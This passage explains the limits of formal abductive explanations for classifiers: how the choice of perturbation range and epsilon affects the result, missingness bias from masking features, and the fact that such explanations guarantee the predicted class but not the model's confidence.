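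Accepting a probabilistic guarantee is another way to get smaller explanations, but it may leave a few harmful combinations. Finding the smallest such explanation is hard in theory, but estimating the probability for a given selection takes little compute, as the sampled stability rates showed.

Critics also object to the inputs that the proofs cover. If free pixels can take any value, one image of meaningless noise can force a pixel into the explanation. Wu and colleagues call such a range unnecessary and unrealistic, so they restrict it to a small ball. But the result then depends heavily on the ball's radius, ε. For one handwritten "0", the explanation shrank as ε fell, and at 1% it was empty because no permitted change could alter the class. The empty result proves that the prediction is robust to slight changes in brightness, but it does not show which pixels would be enough if the others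 were hidden. The ε of 0.5% used for traffic signs is little more than one of the 256 brightness levels.

If each feature can take only its original value or the filler, verification answers the masking question directly, but the counterexamples may reflect missingness bias. For example, if blacking out a patch of irrelevant tissue changed the prediction from "tumour" to "healthy", the program would have to keep that patch in the explanation. The proof would be correct for that model and filler, but the explanation would still point a doctor to the wrong place.

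Even a realistic range does not guarantee how confident the model is. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that an abductive explanation guarantees only the class, so the same explanation can cover both very confident and very uncertain predictions. For example, if a loan applicant's selected features guarantee approval, the model's probability of approval could be 99% for some values of the other features and 51% for others.
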